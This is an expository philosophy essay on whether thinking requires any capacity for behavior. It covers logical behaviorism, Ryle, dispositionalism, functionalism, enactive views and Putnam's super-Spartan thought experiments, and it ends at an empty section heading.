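# Whether thinking requires any capacity for behavior

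## The question and the terms it needs

Philosophers of mind disagree about whether thinking requires any capacity for behavior. People usually learn what others think from what they do and say. In the mid-twentieth century, a number of philosophers went further and held that having a mind consists in behaving, or being ready to behave, in certain ways. Many of their successors defended a weaker connection between mind and behavior. Others deny any connection beyond the fact that human thoughts usually lead, sooner or later, to some movement or speech. "Behavior" here means observable bodily movement, speech or other output. It excludes brain activity, because including it would nearly settle the question by definition.

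Three cases raise the question of whether thinking requires any capacity for behavior. In the first, a woman whose injury has left her unable to move any muscle, even those of her eyes, lies awake and works out that 17 times 19 is 323. In the second, a man dreams that he is arguing with a colleague and, in the dream, spots the flaw in the colleague's reasoning. The third case is imaginary. A creature has been built with sense organs and whatever inner workings a thinker needs, but it has no limbs, voice, muscles or any other output, and it counts the birds that fly by.

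Each description includes thinking. A philosopher who holds that thought requires behavior must either find that behavior in the case or deny that the case is possible as described.

### Behavior, disposition, ability

"Capacity for behavior" can mean several things. Suppose an uninjured man has just done the same sum. If he says "323", he behaves. If he keeps quiet but would say "323" if asked, he has a behavioral disposition, a property by which he tends to give a certain response (the manifestation) to a certain stimulus (here, the question). He has it even if nobody ever asks him, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody strikes it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dispositions* (2006), it seems that an object need never do anything to have the dispositions it has. The simplest analysis of dispositions, which the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle endorsed,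 is a conditional: a thing is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C came about. This formula has known problems with masks, such as packing that keeps a struck glass from breaking but leaves it fragile, and with finks, which remove or create a disposition just when its stimulus arrives.

A person can have an ability without being disposed to use it. A man who has sworn to tell nobody the answer is still able to say "323", because his voice works and he knows the words, but he would not say it if asked. A six-month-old child has neither the ability nor the disposition, but she has a capacity to acquire the ability. Philosophers do not always distinguish these terms (the same encyclopedia entry lists "ability", "capacity", "power" and "tendency" as rough equivalents of "disposition"), so a claim that thought needs a capacity for behavior can be much stronger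 or weaker than it looks.

Anyone who claims that thinking requires a capacity for behavior must say how weak that capacity can be. Galen Strawson faces a similar question in *Mental Reality*, where he defines a mental being as one whose present state makes it capable of experience. He specifies that the being must already have all the equipment that experience needs. With behavior, too, it matters what equipment must already be in place. A paralyzed woman might speak again if her nerves healed, and a built creature without a voice might speak if an engineer gave it one. But if the creature counts as capable of speech because an engineer could add a voice, the requirement excludes nothing that enough engineering could alter, and it is hard to see why anyone would impose it.

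### Necessary, sufficient, and merely good evidence

Behavior is necessary for thought if nothing thinks without it, and sufficient if whatever behaves in the right way thinks. An argument against one of these claims need not count against the other. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argues that two systems could behave alike although one was fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all, because of what goes on inside each between stimulus and response. If he is right, behavior is not sufficient for intelligence, but it could still be necessary, since neither of his systems thinks without behaving. Actors who groan convincingly without feeling pain also count against sufficiency but not against necessity. The cases of the woman, the dreamer and the built creature bear on necessity.

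The claim that thinking requires a capacity for behavior can be constitutive (about what thinking is) or evidential (about what gives anyone reason to believe that something thinks). Suppose the woman had been injured in 1850, worked out 17 times 19 that night, and died before morning. No doctor of the time had an instrument that could have detected the calculation, and no trace of it survives. We may well never be able to know that she did it. It does not follow that she was not thinking, because that depends on what went on in her that night, whether or not her doctors could detect it.

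Inferring one claim from the other requires a further premise, for instance that a statement means no more than the observations that would verify it. The logical positivists, a movement centered in Vienna in the 1920s and 1930s, held a view of this kind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Behaviorism* traces philosophical behaviorism back to it. Without such a premise the inference is unsupported, though it is tempting because people learn words like "believe" and "want" in situations where somebody is visibly doing something. Hilary Putnam (1968), in *Brains and Behaviour*, warns against confusing the preconditions for talking about pain with the preconditions for its existence. Perhaps nobody could have come to use the word "pain" as English speakers do unless people in pain had often winced or cried out, but pain might still occur without wincing.

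Colin McGinn, in *Behaviorism Re-Refuted*, imagines psychologists who are all blind and who read recordings of brain activity in Braille. If the recordings served them better than listening or feeling for other people's movements, they would no longer find it appealing to think that psychology must rest on behavior. He asks how the mind could consist in dispositions to behave simply because behavior is the evidence people have. That is a bad reason for the constitutive claim, but a philosopher may have better ones, which would need their own answer.

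### Thinking, believing and feeling

An occurrent thought, such as doing a sum, happens at a particular time and takes a while. A standing belief is one that a person has even when she isn't thinking about it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Eve, who believes that birds are cute. Her belief is occurrent when she is watching a sparrow take a dust bath and thinking that birds are cute, and standing the rest of the time. Strawson's example is Louis, a man in dreamless sleep. Louis is experiencing nothing, yet he still believes that water is wet and prefers black olives to green.

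A dispositional account suits standing beliefs rather well. Louis's belief about water at three in the morning looks more like a readiness than an event, whereas the half-minute in which the woman multiplies 17 by 19 looks like an event. U. T. Place draws a similar distinction in *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956). He thinks that analyzing knowing, believing, understanding and remembering as dispositions to behave is fundamentally sound, but that sensation and mental imagery require some inner process. So showing that belief requires a disposition to behave would not yet show anything about mental arithmetic.

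Strawson is willing to go further and deny that sleeping Louis has any mental phenomena, strictly speaking. He compares Louis's brain to a compact disc of a Beethoven quartet. The disc on the shelf is a recording of that quartet, but no music is playing. He admits that he has no proof, but he thinks the intuition deserves respect. On this view, standing beliefs are not part of the dispute, and a behavioral requirement has to fit occurrent thought.

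Thought also differs from experience. Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, uses "phenomenal consciousness" for experience, or what it is like to be in a state, and "access-consciousness" for a state's availability for reasoning and for rationally guiding speech and action. An author who uses "conscious" in the second sense has already linked consciousness to behavior by definition. A toothache is an experience that involves no reasoning. Strawson describes a familiar case that suggests thought can also occur without experience, in which someone leaves a logic problem, goes on holiday, gives it no conscious thought and returns able to see the way forward. It is natural to say that this person has been thinking about the problem without experiencing it, although Strawson grants that a determined opponent will call this mere mechanism.

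The difference matters because much of the literature is about pain, Putnam's stock example of a mental word. If he is right that someone could be in pain with no tendency to show it, his conclusion extends to thought only if thinking is tied to behavior no more closely than pain is. A follower of Place would dispute that for belief and understanding. Similarly, proof that a sleeper has experiences while dreaming would not by itself show that he reasons.

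### The main schools

"Behaviorism" is a name for several doctrines. Methodological behaviorists, such as the psychologist John Watson, hold that psychology should study what organisms do, not their mental states. Psychological behaviorists, most notably B. F. Skinner, try to explain what organisms do by stimuli, responses and histories of reward. Neither program has to deny that silent thoughts occur, because a psychologist can simply decline to study them. Logical behaviorism bears directly on whether thinking requires a capacity for behavior, because it is a doctrine about what statements about minds mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Functionalism* (2004) gives an example: on this view, "Henry has a toothache" means something like "Henry is disposed, other things being equal, to moan and rub his jaw". Weaker versions drop the translation and claim only that statements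 about minds entail statements about actual or possible behavior.

Dispositionalism, usually a view about belief, is the view that believing something is having a certain set of dispositions. These need not all be dispositions to behave. Eric Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, starts from Ryle's account and adds dispositions to have experiences and to think further thoughts. A completely paralyzed person could have such dispositions, for example a tendency to feel surprised on learning that the bank is shut, or to draw a conclusion silently. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that these improvements to dispositionalism fail.

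Functionalists hold that what makes a state a thought or a pain is its role, meaning its causal relations to sensory stimulation, other mental states and behavior, and not what it is made of. In a deliberately crude example, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire for the state to end, anxiety and, where no stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block describes functionalism as a new incarnation of behaviorism. Behaviorists identify a mental state with a disposition to act in certain ways given certain inputs. Functionalists keep behavior in the definition but add dispositions to have further mental states, and they make the outcome depend on the mental states already present.

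The identity theory, which Place helped to introduce, holds that each type of mental state is a type of neural state. Pain, for example, might turn out to be the firing of certain nerve fibers. Behavior is not part of this identity, so the paralyzed woman poses no difficulty for the theory, provided her brain is in the right state. The built creature might pose one because of its materials. If nothing in it resembles a neuron, then on this theory it seems unable to share human thoughts, however freely it moves.

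### Five candidate requirements

One could demand that every thought come with some movement at the time, but that would abolish silent thinking. The serious candidates, from the closest tie to the loosest, are these. Thinking requires:

1. **Behavior at some time.** The thinker must at some point have moved, spoken or produced some other output. Hardly anyone defends this as a general rule; the psychologist E. C. Tolman came near it in 1932 when, as Place reports, he took consciousness to be a special type of behavior.
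2. **A present disposition to behave.** The thinker must now be such that it would respond in certain ways to certain stimuli. This is the logical behaviorists' position, and Ryle is the usual example.
3. **A disposition that something may block permanently.** The thinker must have the disposition, but a mask may keep it from ever manifesting. Dispositionalists can hold this if they agree that a glass in packing stays fragile.
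4. **A tie through species, history or functional role.** The thinker's own states may never issue in behavior, so long as they are of a kind that does so in its species, did so in its past, or has behavior in its defining role. Functionalists hold versions of this.
5. **Nothing behavioral.** Strawson holds this and argues for it with the Weather Watchers, imaginary beings that cannot behave at all; Putnam holds it about pain.

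Neil Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, takes the primary target of Strawson's story to be the idea that wanting is a disposition to act, so applying the story to thought also requires a further argument.

Meeting a requirement that looks stricter does not guarantee meeting the next one. The paralyzed woman talked and walked for years, so she has behaved at some time. But she would not say "323" if someone asked her now, so on the simple conditional formula she has no present disposition to say it. If her paralysis is a mask, she has the disposition after all. The dreamer is in a similar position, except that waking him restores his speech (though perhaps not his memory of the argument). The built creature has never behaved, and unless the prospect of fitting it with limbs counts for something, it has no disposition to be masked. Whether it can count as thinking then depends on whether its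 inner states can have the right functional role without ever producing behavior. If they cannot, only someone who requires nothing behavioral can accept the story as told.

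## The case that thinking consists in behavior or readiness to behave

The logical positivists and Ryle gave the behavioral requirement its classic defense. The positivists derived it from a theory of meaning in the 1930s, and Ryle reached it in the 1940s by looking at how people use words such as "clever", "careful" and "believes".

### The argument from verification

Rudolf Carnap (1932), in *Psychology in Physical Language*, analyzes "Mr. A is now excited" as ascribing a physical structure to A's body, especially his central nervous system. The structure goes with a fast pulse and fast breathing, and it disposes A to give vehement and factually unsatisfactory answers to questions and to move in an agitated way when stimulated. Carnap compares this sentence to the claim of a builder who looks at a wooden post and declares it very firm. The builder could be wrong, so he is claiming more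 than he sees. He is claiming that the wood has a structure that will barely distort under a light load. Nobody thinks that the post also contains a hidden firmness that accompanies this structure and is expressed in it, and Carnap asks why anyone should think differently about A's excitement.

The argument rests on Carnap's criterion of meaning, by which the content of a sentence lies in the reports of immediate observation that one can deduce from it. Two sentences that yield the same reports therefore have the same meaning, and a sentence that yields none has no meaning. Every observation that supports "A is excited" equally supports the corresponding sentence about A's bodily state, so by this criterion a psychologist who insists that A's excitement is something over and above that state adds no content.

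Carnap argues that A's own report of what he feels doesn't settle the matter, because testimony is useful only to a hearer who already understands it. If no observation could bear on "A felt anger, and I don't mean anything bodily", the sentence doesn't gain a meaning when A says it, any more than it would if bright patterns in the sky spelled it out. Carnap also rejects the argument from analogy, on which I feel anger when I shout and so other people who shout probably feel it too. We can infer what is in one matchbox from what is in another that looks the same, because somebody can open the second box and check, but no such check is possible for a nonbodily feeling in another person.

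Carl Hempel, another member of the movement, argued similarly in a 1935 paper. He held that the statement that a man has a toothache abbreviates a list of the conditions that would verify it: he weeps, he answers "I have a toothache" when asked what is wrong, a dentist finds a decayed tooth, and certain processes occur in his nervous system. Hempel thought it followed from logic that some sentence in physical terms is equivalent to the one about the toothache, but that identifying that sentence required empirical research. The summary in *Methodology* (2000), part of a volume of Hempel's essays, describes the paper as a period piece and its position as a version of the identity theory.

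The last item on Hempel's list counts brain processes as verification, which makes the argument hard to use to show that thought requires behavior. Carnap accepts brain processes too. He notes that physicists once defined temperature by what happens to mercury in contact with a body and now define it as the mean kinetic energy of molecules, and he expects psychology to replace dispositions with descriptions of the nervous system in the same way. He also denies that "A now sees red" has the same content as "A now says 'I see red'", because seeing red leads to the remark only under certain circumstances.

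So the paralyzed woman who works out 17 times 19 need not be a counterexample to either author's view, because an observer with good enough instruments could in principle check what her brain was doing. The argument requires only that a thought make some observable physical difference. It would show that thinking requires behavior if outward movement were the only admissible test, but neither author says that it is, although Carnap did say that his position broadly coincided with behaviorism. In a 1957 note he moved further from behaviorism. He still held that psychological statements give information about a person's physical state, but he now thought that scientific psychology should introduce its terms as theoretical concepts, connected to observation by rules, and not as dispositions to overt behavior.

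The criterion of meaning is also hard to defend. It isn't a report of observation, and no such reports seem to follow from it, so it apparently doesn't meet its own standard. It could be treated as a recommendation instead, but then a philosopher who believes in unobservable mental states can decline it.

### The argument from learning

Carnap explains how a tired child learns to say "Now I am happy to be in bed". Her mother had earlier said "Now you are happy to be in bed" in similar circumstances, based on what she could perceive of the state of the child's body. The child picked up the habit of saying the same words in the same state. On this account, her sentence expresses the kind of physical state that other people can observe, even when she uses it about herself.

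As it stands, this adds little to the argument from verification. Carnap says that the mother's sentence can designate only a physical state "according to our earlier analysis", and that analysis depends on the criterion of meaning. Without that criterion, one could say that the mother saw signs of happiness and was teaching the word for whatever they indicated.

Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, gives a version of the argument that does not need the criterion. He argues against what he calls "the dogma of the Ghost in the Machine", a picture he traces to Descartes. On this picture, each person has a public bodily history and a private mental history that only that person can inspect, and mental words stand for episodes in the private history. But teachers, magistrates, novelists, parents and non-commissioned officers use these words about other people all day, mostly correctly, and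 they know how to find out when they are wrong. If the words stood for episodes that no onlooker could detect, nobody could tell whether they were applying them correctly to anyone else, and this practice would not exist. The words must therefore get their meaning from things that people can find out about each other.

This is a good argument against private episodes of Descartes's kind. It is weaker against the view that a thought is an inner physical event that usually has public effects. On that view, people could learn the word "thinking" and correct each other's use of it from those effects, even though the word refers to the inner event. The argument also doesn't require every thought to have such effects. Children learn the word "fire" from flames they can see, but a methanol fire is still a fire even though its flame is almost invisible in daylight. Putnam's warning about the word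 "pain" also applies to "thinking".

### Ryle on intelligence and belief

Ryle thinks the doctrine of the Ghost in the Machine rests on a category mistake. In one of his examples, a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories, then asks where the University is. The visitor has mistaken the University for another thing of the same kind as the colleges. In another example, a foreigner watching cricket for the first time sees who bowls and who bats but cannot see whose job it is to contribute the team spirit. Team spirit is roughly the keenness with which the players do their jobs, and "performing a task keenly is not performing two tasks".

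Ryle believes the same goes for doing something intelligently. A chess player who makes a clever move does one thing, rather than first thinking and then moving. If a move were clever only because clever planning came before it, that planning would need clever planning before it, and so on forever. At some point a person must do something intelligently without planning it first, and the chess move can be such an act. The move is clever because of the skill it comes from. The player would have replied differently to a different threat, he notices his own mistakes, and he can apply the lesson in the next game. These are facts about what he can and would do. The regress shows only that intelligent action does not always need a prior act of thinking, and people do sometimes stop and think first.

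Ryle gives a similar account of belief. His example is a skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. The skater is ready to say so, to agree with others who say so and to object when they deny it. He draws conclusions from it, skates warily and warns other skaters. Unlike solubility, which is marked by dissolving in water, this disposition has many different manifestations, and they belong together only because they all suit someone who takes the ice to be thin.

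But Ryle's skater is also prone to tell *himself* that the ice is thin, to shudder, and to dwell in imagination on possible disasters. Silently telling oneself something and picturing an accident are not observable movements. If they count, a skater who has since lost all power of movement still has much of what believing involves. The previous section took Ryle as the usual example of someone who requires a present disposition to behave, but this passage suggests that he required less.

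### What Rodin's Thinker is doing

In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle grants that much ordinary thinking takes the form of silent monologue, usually with some visual imagery, but he denies that the silence makes it thinking. A boy can do the same sum aloud, on paper or in his head, and the same standards determine whether he does it well. The silent version also comes later, since children have to talk aloud before they can talk silently to themselves, much as they read aloud before they read under their breath.

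Even if Ryle is right about the order in which children learn these things, he has explained how people come to think silently, but not what is happening when they do. The woman's multiplication is an event but not a movement. It may leave her disposed to answer "323", but only once she has finished.

He returned to the problem in several later papers, including *Thinking and Reflecting* and *The Thinking of Thoughts*, both from 1968. In the second, Ryle asks what Rodin's statue *Le Penseur*, the seated man with his chin on his hand, is supposed to be doing. He approaches the question by comparing a boy whose right eyelid twitches with another who winks his right eye at a friend. A camera would record the same movement in both cases, and Ryle calls a description of that movement alone thin. A thick description adds that the second boy is trying to send a message to a particular person, in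 an agreed code, without others noticing. The second boy does not perform a separate inner act of winking in addition to contracting his eyelid.

The thin description of the Thinker may be that he is murmuring a few words, perhaps only to himself. A man reciting a poem to pass the time could be doing the same. The Thinker's murmuring is thinking because he has a problem he cannot yet solve and is trying out words and half-formed steps to see whether they lead anywhere. This explains rather well why no particular inner ingredient, such as an image or a sentence, seems to be the thinking itself. Still, a thick description, which includes what the man is attempting, needs something to describe. If the Thinker's lips are still, that something is inner speech or imagery, which is not behavior in the sense of observable output.

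Scholars therefore dispute whether Ryle was a behaviorist. In 1949 he predicted that readers would call his book behaviorist, and thought the label would do no harm. In 1971, introducing a volume of his collected papers, he wrote that neither a behaviorist-leaning nor a Cartesian account of thinking would do. Jay Moore, a psychologist who has written on the history of behaviorism, distinguishes logical behaviorism from conceptual analysis, a largely British project that aims to map what Ryle called the "logical geography" of ordinary concepts. Later critics attacked the doctrine that mental states are nothing over and above behavior and dispositions to behave, which is tidier than any view Ryle consistently held.

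### The circle of belief and desire

The tidier doctrine has a problem that Roderick Chisholm, in *Perceiving*, and Peter Geach, in *Mental Acts*, both pressed in 1957. Take one belief and try to spell it out. Anna believes that it is about to rain. A first attempt:

*Anna believes that it is about to rain if and only if she would take an umbrella if she went out.*

Anna may enjoy getting wet. So the analysis has to say that she would take an umbrella if she went out *and wanted to stay dry*. Wanting is a mental state, and a behaviorist owes an analysis of it as well. The obvious one is that Anna wants to stay dry if and only if she would do whatever she believed would keep her dry. Put that into the analysis of her belief about rain, and the word "believed" is back. (She must also believe that umbrellas keep rain off, and that the thing in the hall is an umbrella.)

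Speech looks more promising, since people generally say what they believe, but what they say also depends on their other mental states. One might propose that Anna believes it is about to rain if and only if she would say so if asked. But her answer may not match her belief if she wants to get her guests out of the house, is afraid of seeming gloomy, or misunderstands the question.

Geach's example is Samuel Johnson, who stood bareheaded in the market-place at Uttoxeter as a penance. Geach suggests that Johnson may have begun by waiting there for a threatened shower. Only someone who knew that Johnson wanted to do penance could recognize this as the behavior of a man who expected rain.

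One possible response is to give up the conditional and hold that Anna is disposed to say that it will rain even when something would stop her from saying it. Schlosser replies in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable* that this avoids the counterexamples but does not resolve the difficulty. Anna's wish to mislead her guests does more than interfere with her belief. How beliefs combine with desires to produce action is part of what beliefs and desires are, so an analysis that omits this is missing something essential.

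The circle rules out defining belief in terms of behavior. The weaker claim that every believer must have some disposition to behave can survive, since it need not define anything, but the circle makes it harder to argue for. If a belief has no behavior of its own, and what a believer does depends on what else she wants, then with suitable desires she might do nothing at all. Putnam based his attack on behaviorism on roughly this sort of person, one who feels pain and never shows it.

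### Schlosser's repair

Functionalists also define mental states partly by their relations to one another, and they have a standard way out of the circle. It is a device called a Ramsey sentence, which replaces each mental term with a variable and says that there are states related in the way described. A toy version for Anna would be:

*Anna believes that it is about to rain if and only if there are states x₁ and x₂ such that dark clouds tend to cause x₁, past soakings tend to cause x₂, x₁ and x₂ together tend to cause umbrella-carrying, and Anna is in x₁.*

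Here x₁ takes the place of the belief and x₂ takes the place of the desire to stay dry, but no mental word occurs after "if and only if". The definition specifies the two states together, by their places in one pattern. A realistic version would need many more states.

Schlosser thinks that behaviorists can use this device, although most philosophers have assumed that behaviorism offers no inner states to put in place of the variables. A glass is fragile because of its molecular structure, and a behavioral disposition similarly has a causal basis, some intrinsic property of the person or of a part of the person. Causal bases can interact. Someone who is disposed to fall asleep when tired and to become jittery after too much coffee may lie awake exhausted because the basis of the second disposition interferes with that of the first. So the behaviorist can let x₁ and x₂ range over the causal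 bases of behavioral dispositions, which removes the circularity. Schlosser suggests that nobody saw this earlier because the old conditional analysis assigned dispositions to the whole person and did not mention their causal bases.

Schlosser says that the result is still behaviorism, because a behaviorist may accept inner states as long as they are only the bases of behavioral dispositions, whereas functionalists accept inner states that *represent* things. This distinction is questionable, because a functionalist can define pain by its causes and effects without saying that pain represents anything, and such a functionalist would be hard to tell apart from Schlosser's behaviorist. But the restriction to bases of behavioral dispositions does matter to whether thought requires a capacity for behavior. The built creature's inner states interact, but they do not appear to be the basis of any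 disposition to behave.

### Inner speech and distant goals

Schlosser defends behaviorism against the charge of circularity but rejects it for two other reasons. One concerns goals that people have before they know how to pursue them, such as a woman's intention to do a master's degree in law. No single type of behavior counts as doing the degree, in the way that one type of movement counts as lifting a glass. A behaviorist might appeal to a cluster of dispositions, such as dispositions to fill in forms and write to universities, but at this early stage she has not settled on any of these steps and may have no beliefs about which are needed. A behaviorist could answer that she is at least disposed to say "yes" if asked whether she means to study law. That seems true, but it makes her intention depend on a remark that has little to do with carrying it out.

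His other objection concerns silent thought. Someone asked to think silently about what she did yesterday will probably hear words in her head and picture some of the places she went. These are events that happen at particular times, so they are not dispositions. Even if they manifest dispositions, they do not do so in overt behavior. Behaviorists recognize only behavioral dispositions and their overt manifestations, and inner speech is neither.

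A behaviorist has a few possible replies. Watson proposed that thinking is largely talking to oneself with tiny movements of the speech muscles. That would make it behavior, but a person whose muscles do not work could not think in that way. One could instead follow Ryle's treatment of the skater and allow dispositions to manifest inwardly. That accommodates the woman's multiplication but gives up the claim that mental life consists in behavior and readiness for it. Or, since Schlosser already allows the behaviorist inner states as causal bases, one could add inner events and say that inner speech is activity in those bases. This position is coherent, but it too treats some actual thinking as something other than behavior.

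Schlosser also concludes that inner speech must consist of mental representations, but he has less support for this. Showing that an event is not a bodily movement does not establish what kind of event it is, and inner speech could be a brain process even if talk of representation turned out to be a mistake. The part of his argument that counts against a behavioral account of occurrent thought does not need this further conclusion.

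### Enactive and sensorimotor views

Some recent philosophers and psychologists have given action a large role in the mind without reviving logical behaviorism. They usually start from perception. Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë, in *A Sensorimotor Account of Vision and Visual Consciousness* (2001), argue that seeing is a way of exploring the environment. A perceiver has to master "sensorimotor contingencies", the rules by which sensory stimulation changes as she moves. When she walks toward a tree, its image on her retina expands. When she turns her eyes to the left, the image slides across the retina. On this theory, touch and hearing feel different from sight because they follow different rules.

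To be visually *aware* of something, the perceiver must also be drawing on her exercise of this mastery in her thinking, planning or speech. A driver deep in conversation may steer round a parked car without being aware of it in this sense. So the theory uses thinking to explain visual awareness, and does not include the claim that thinking itself consists in exploring anything.

In *Action in Perception* (2004), Noë denies that the theory implies that paralyzed people cannot see. The theory requires a practical understanding of how stimulation depends on movement. People with quadriplegia can move their eyes and heads, and they can move about in a wheelchair. More importantly, he says, paralysis does not destroy the understanding. A paralyzed person still grasps what would happen to the scene before her if she turned to the left. On this view, perception depends on a kind of know-how and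 not on present movement, so Noë's position differs considerably from the view that a mind must be able to act at the time.

In *Consciousness in Action* (1998) and "Perception and Action" (2001), Susan Hurley rejects the view that perception is input to the mind, action is output, and thought sits in between. This view assumes that causes run mainly one way, from perception to action, and that each is merely a means to the other. Hurley argues that behaviorists gave up only the second assumption, which left them open to the charge of verificationism. She rejects both, holding that perception and action each depend on loops in which motor signals and sensory processing affect each other. Some of these loops run entirely inside the nervous system.

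A finding about paralyzed eyes illustrates the kind of dependence Hurley means. When people whose eye muscles are paralyzed try to look to the right, the scene seems to them to jump to the right, although neither their eyes nor the images on their retinas have moved. Here a motor signal changes what they see without any movement, so Hurley's claim about action does not imply that a paralyzed person stops perceiving.

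In a 2005 review of Noë's book, Block objected that such evidence shows that movement and motor signals are among the *causes* of experience, but not that they are part of what experience is. An experiment that Noë discusses does not show this either. In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in pairs. One kitten walked around while harnessed to a basket that carried the other, so both received much the same visual stimulation. The carried kittens later failed to put out their paws as a surface approached and did not avoid a steep drop. They may not have learned to see properly, or they may have seen well enough but not learned to guide their paws by what they saw.

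Noë's answer about paralysis also fits people who once moved better than it fits beings that never have. The woman who multiplies 17 by 19 moved about for years before her injury, so it is reasonable to credit her with the know-how he describes. A being that had never moved could not have acquired it by practice. Unless such a being could be born or built with the know-how, the theory seems to imply that it could not see. Because the theory is about perception, it leaves open whether the being could still do arithmetic.

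## Putnam's case of people who feel pain and never show it

The best-known story of people who hide their pain completely comes from Putnam's *Brains and Behavior* (1965), which he had read to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in December 1961. By then, he says, no philosopher still believed that talk about minds could be translated into talk about behavior. The positivists had been inspired by Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead, who reduced the theory of numbers to sets in detail. Nobody produced even one corresponding reduction of mental events to behavior.

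Many philosophers had retreated to two weaker claims. One is that statements about minds *entail* some statements about behavior, because of what mental words mean. The other is that translating mental talk into talk about behavior fails only for the superficial reason that mental talk is vaguer. Putnam attacks both. The first bears directly on whether a mind needs any capacity for behavior, because if "she is in pain" entails "she is disposed to behave in such a way", then nothing without that disposition can be in pain.

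### Diseases and their symptoms

Putnam first compares pain to polio. Doctors originally recognized polio by its symptoms. After they discovered that a virus causes it, they said that some patients with every symptom had never had polio, because they did not have the virus. If "polio" had meant "these symptoms together", that would have been a contradiction.

Putnam thinks the discovery that a virus causes polio did not change the meaning of the word "polio". If it had, doctors who said "I believe polio is caused by a virus" before anybody knew would have been wrong, since polio in the old sense did not always come from a virus. A doctor who suspected that a patient with all the textbook symptoms had something other than polio would have been contradicting himself. It is more sensible to define such a disease as whatever is normally responsible for certain symptoms. Doctors can then discover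 that it has one cause or several, and that somebody had polio without any of the usual signs.

Putnam compares Hempel's analysis of toothache to treating "he has polio" as an abbreviation for a list of symptoms. He argues that pain normally causes wincing and groaning, and that "causes are not logical constructions out of their effects".

Putnam uses multiple sclerosis to argue that it is not a necessary truth that a disease normally produces its symptoms. Suppose that researchers trace the disease to a virus, then find that the same virus produces different symptoms at lower temperatures. They could then describe a colder world in which multiple sclerosis does not normally produce the symptoms by which people first identified it. Those symptoms helped to fix what the name refers to, but the disease can occur without them. He thinks there could likewise be worlds with pain and no pain behavior.

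Putnam admits that the analogy has limits. A man can have severe polio without knowing it, but not severe pain. A behaviorist might explain this by saying that a sincere report of pain, from someone who knows the language, logically guarantees that the speaker is in pain. Putnam replies that this would help behaviorism only if sincerity were reducible to overt behavior. He offers a different explanation, which doesn't refer to behavior. If a person can't tell her situation apart from one in which she is in pain, then she is in pain, whereas a scene that she can't tell apart from one containing a pink elephant need not contain an elephant.

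A follower of Ryle would also deny that pain causes anything. On Ryle's view, as Block reports it, brittleness is just the fact that something breaks easily, not a cause of its breaking, and a mental state could be a similar fact about a person. The disease analogy shows how a mental word could get its meaning from behavior while referring to something else, but it doesn't show that "pain" works that way. Putnam relies on imagined people to show that.

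### Super-Spartans

The "super-spartans" are a community whose adults can suppress all involuntary pain behavior. They don't wince, scream, flinch, sob, clench their fists or sweat. They feel pain and dislike it as much as anyone, and they sometimes mention it, in pleasant, even voices. This takes great effort, but they have trained for years and have what they consider important ideological reasons for doing it.

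This breaks the connection between pain and one kind of behavior. Speaks (2006), in *Some objections to behaviorism*, lists three other features of the case that a behaviorist could still appeal to, all of which Putnam removes: the adults report their pain, their young children cry, and their pains have the usual causes.

Putnam first considers the objection that a species can feel pain only if its immature members show untrained pain responses. He doubts that this condition is clear enough to apply to an unfamiliar species such as Martians. Avoidance is not a reliable sign of pain, because creatures also avoid what disgusts, frightens or bores them. He also extends the story so that, after millions of years, the super-Spartans start to have children who are born fully trained. The newborns speak the adult language, know the multiplication table, have political opinions and share the community's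 belief that one must not show pain. Nobody in the species then has an untrained pain response, though they may have untrained *desires* to respond, which they always overcome.

Putnam argues that it would be odd to deny that these people feel pain. He imagines that outsiders convert one adult to their own way of thinking. The man begins to wince and groan, and he reports that his pains are no more intense than before. A behaviorist who requires natural pain responses somewhere in the species must now say it is proper to credit the whole species with pain, because this one man has supplied them. The behaviorist must also say that if the man had never lived, it would have been improper to say that any of the others felt pain. It is hard to believe that one man's change of mind could determine whether millions of people can be said to suffer.

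It is easier to imagine pain without its usual causes. Putnam suggests a species that feels pain only when a magnetic field is present, although the field does no detectable damage to their bodies or nerves. If they too become super-Spartans, their pains have none of the normal causes, and the only normal effect left is what they say.

### The X-worlders

Putnam also imagines an "X-world" of "super-super-spartans", who have followed their code of hiding pain for so long that they no longer even talk about it. They pretend not to know the word or what it stands for. An X-worlder may still think to himself that the pain is intolerable, that he will scream if it lasts another minute, and that screaming would disgrace his family. If pains consisted of behavior, these people would have none, but they do have pains and know it.

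Putnam concludes that logical behaviorism is a mistake if this story contains no hidden contradiction. Pains lead to behavior only in combination with beliefs, desires and ideological attitudes. He writes, "From the statement 'X has a pain' by itself no behavioral statement follows", not even one qualified by "normally" or "probably".

Putnam's imaginary people can count against a theory of actual human beings because the theory claims a necessary connection between pain and behavior. If being in pain entails behaving in a certain way, then pain without that behavior is impossible, so one possible exception is enough to refute the theory. The X-world would be irrelevant if behaviorists claimed only that people in pain usually wince.

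Whether the story rules out the qualified statements depends on what "normally" means. If it means "in most cases", the X-world is a counterexample, since nearly all pains there lead to no visible response. But "normally" can also mean "when nothing interferes", and the X-worlders' code interferes. Schwitzgebel makes this reply in *Why I Evince No Worry about Super-Spartans* (2017), comparing the code to devices that stop sugar from dissolving. Putnam's description fits this reply, because an X-worlder who expects to scream if the pain goes on for another minute seems to have a strong tendency to scream. Putnam says little about what X-worlders would do if nothing held them back.

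One could also doubt that anyone can keep up so complete a pretense. An article published by the Royal Institute of Philosophy raises this doubt about philosophical zombies, imaginary beings physically identical to humans but without any experience. It argues that a total pretense would not be a pretense but "a way of life in its own right". The objection has less force against X-worlders because, unlike zombies, they have experiences that their behavior could misrepresent. An X-worlder feels pain, wants to cry out and has a reason not to, so he has something to conceal even if he never slips. Anyone who denies that this is pretending must already think that concealment has to show in behavior at some point.

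### Could anyone find out?

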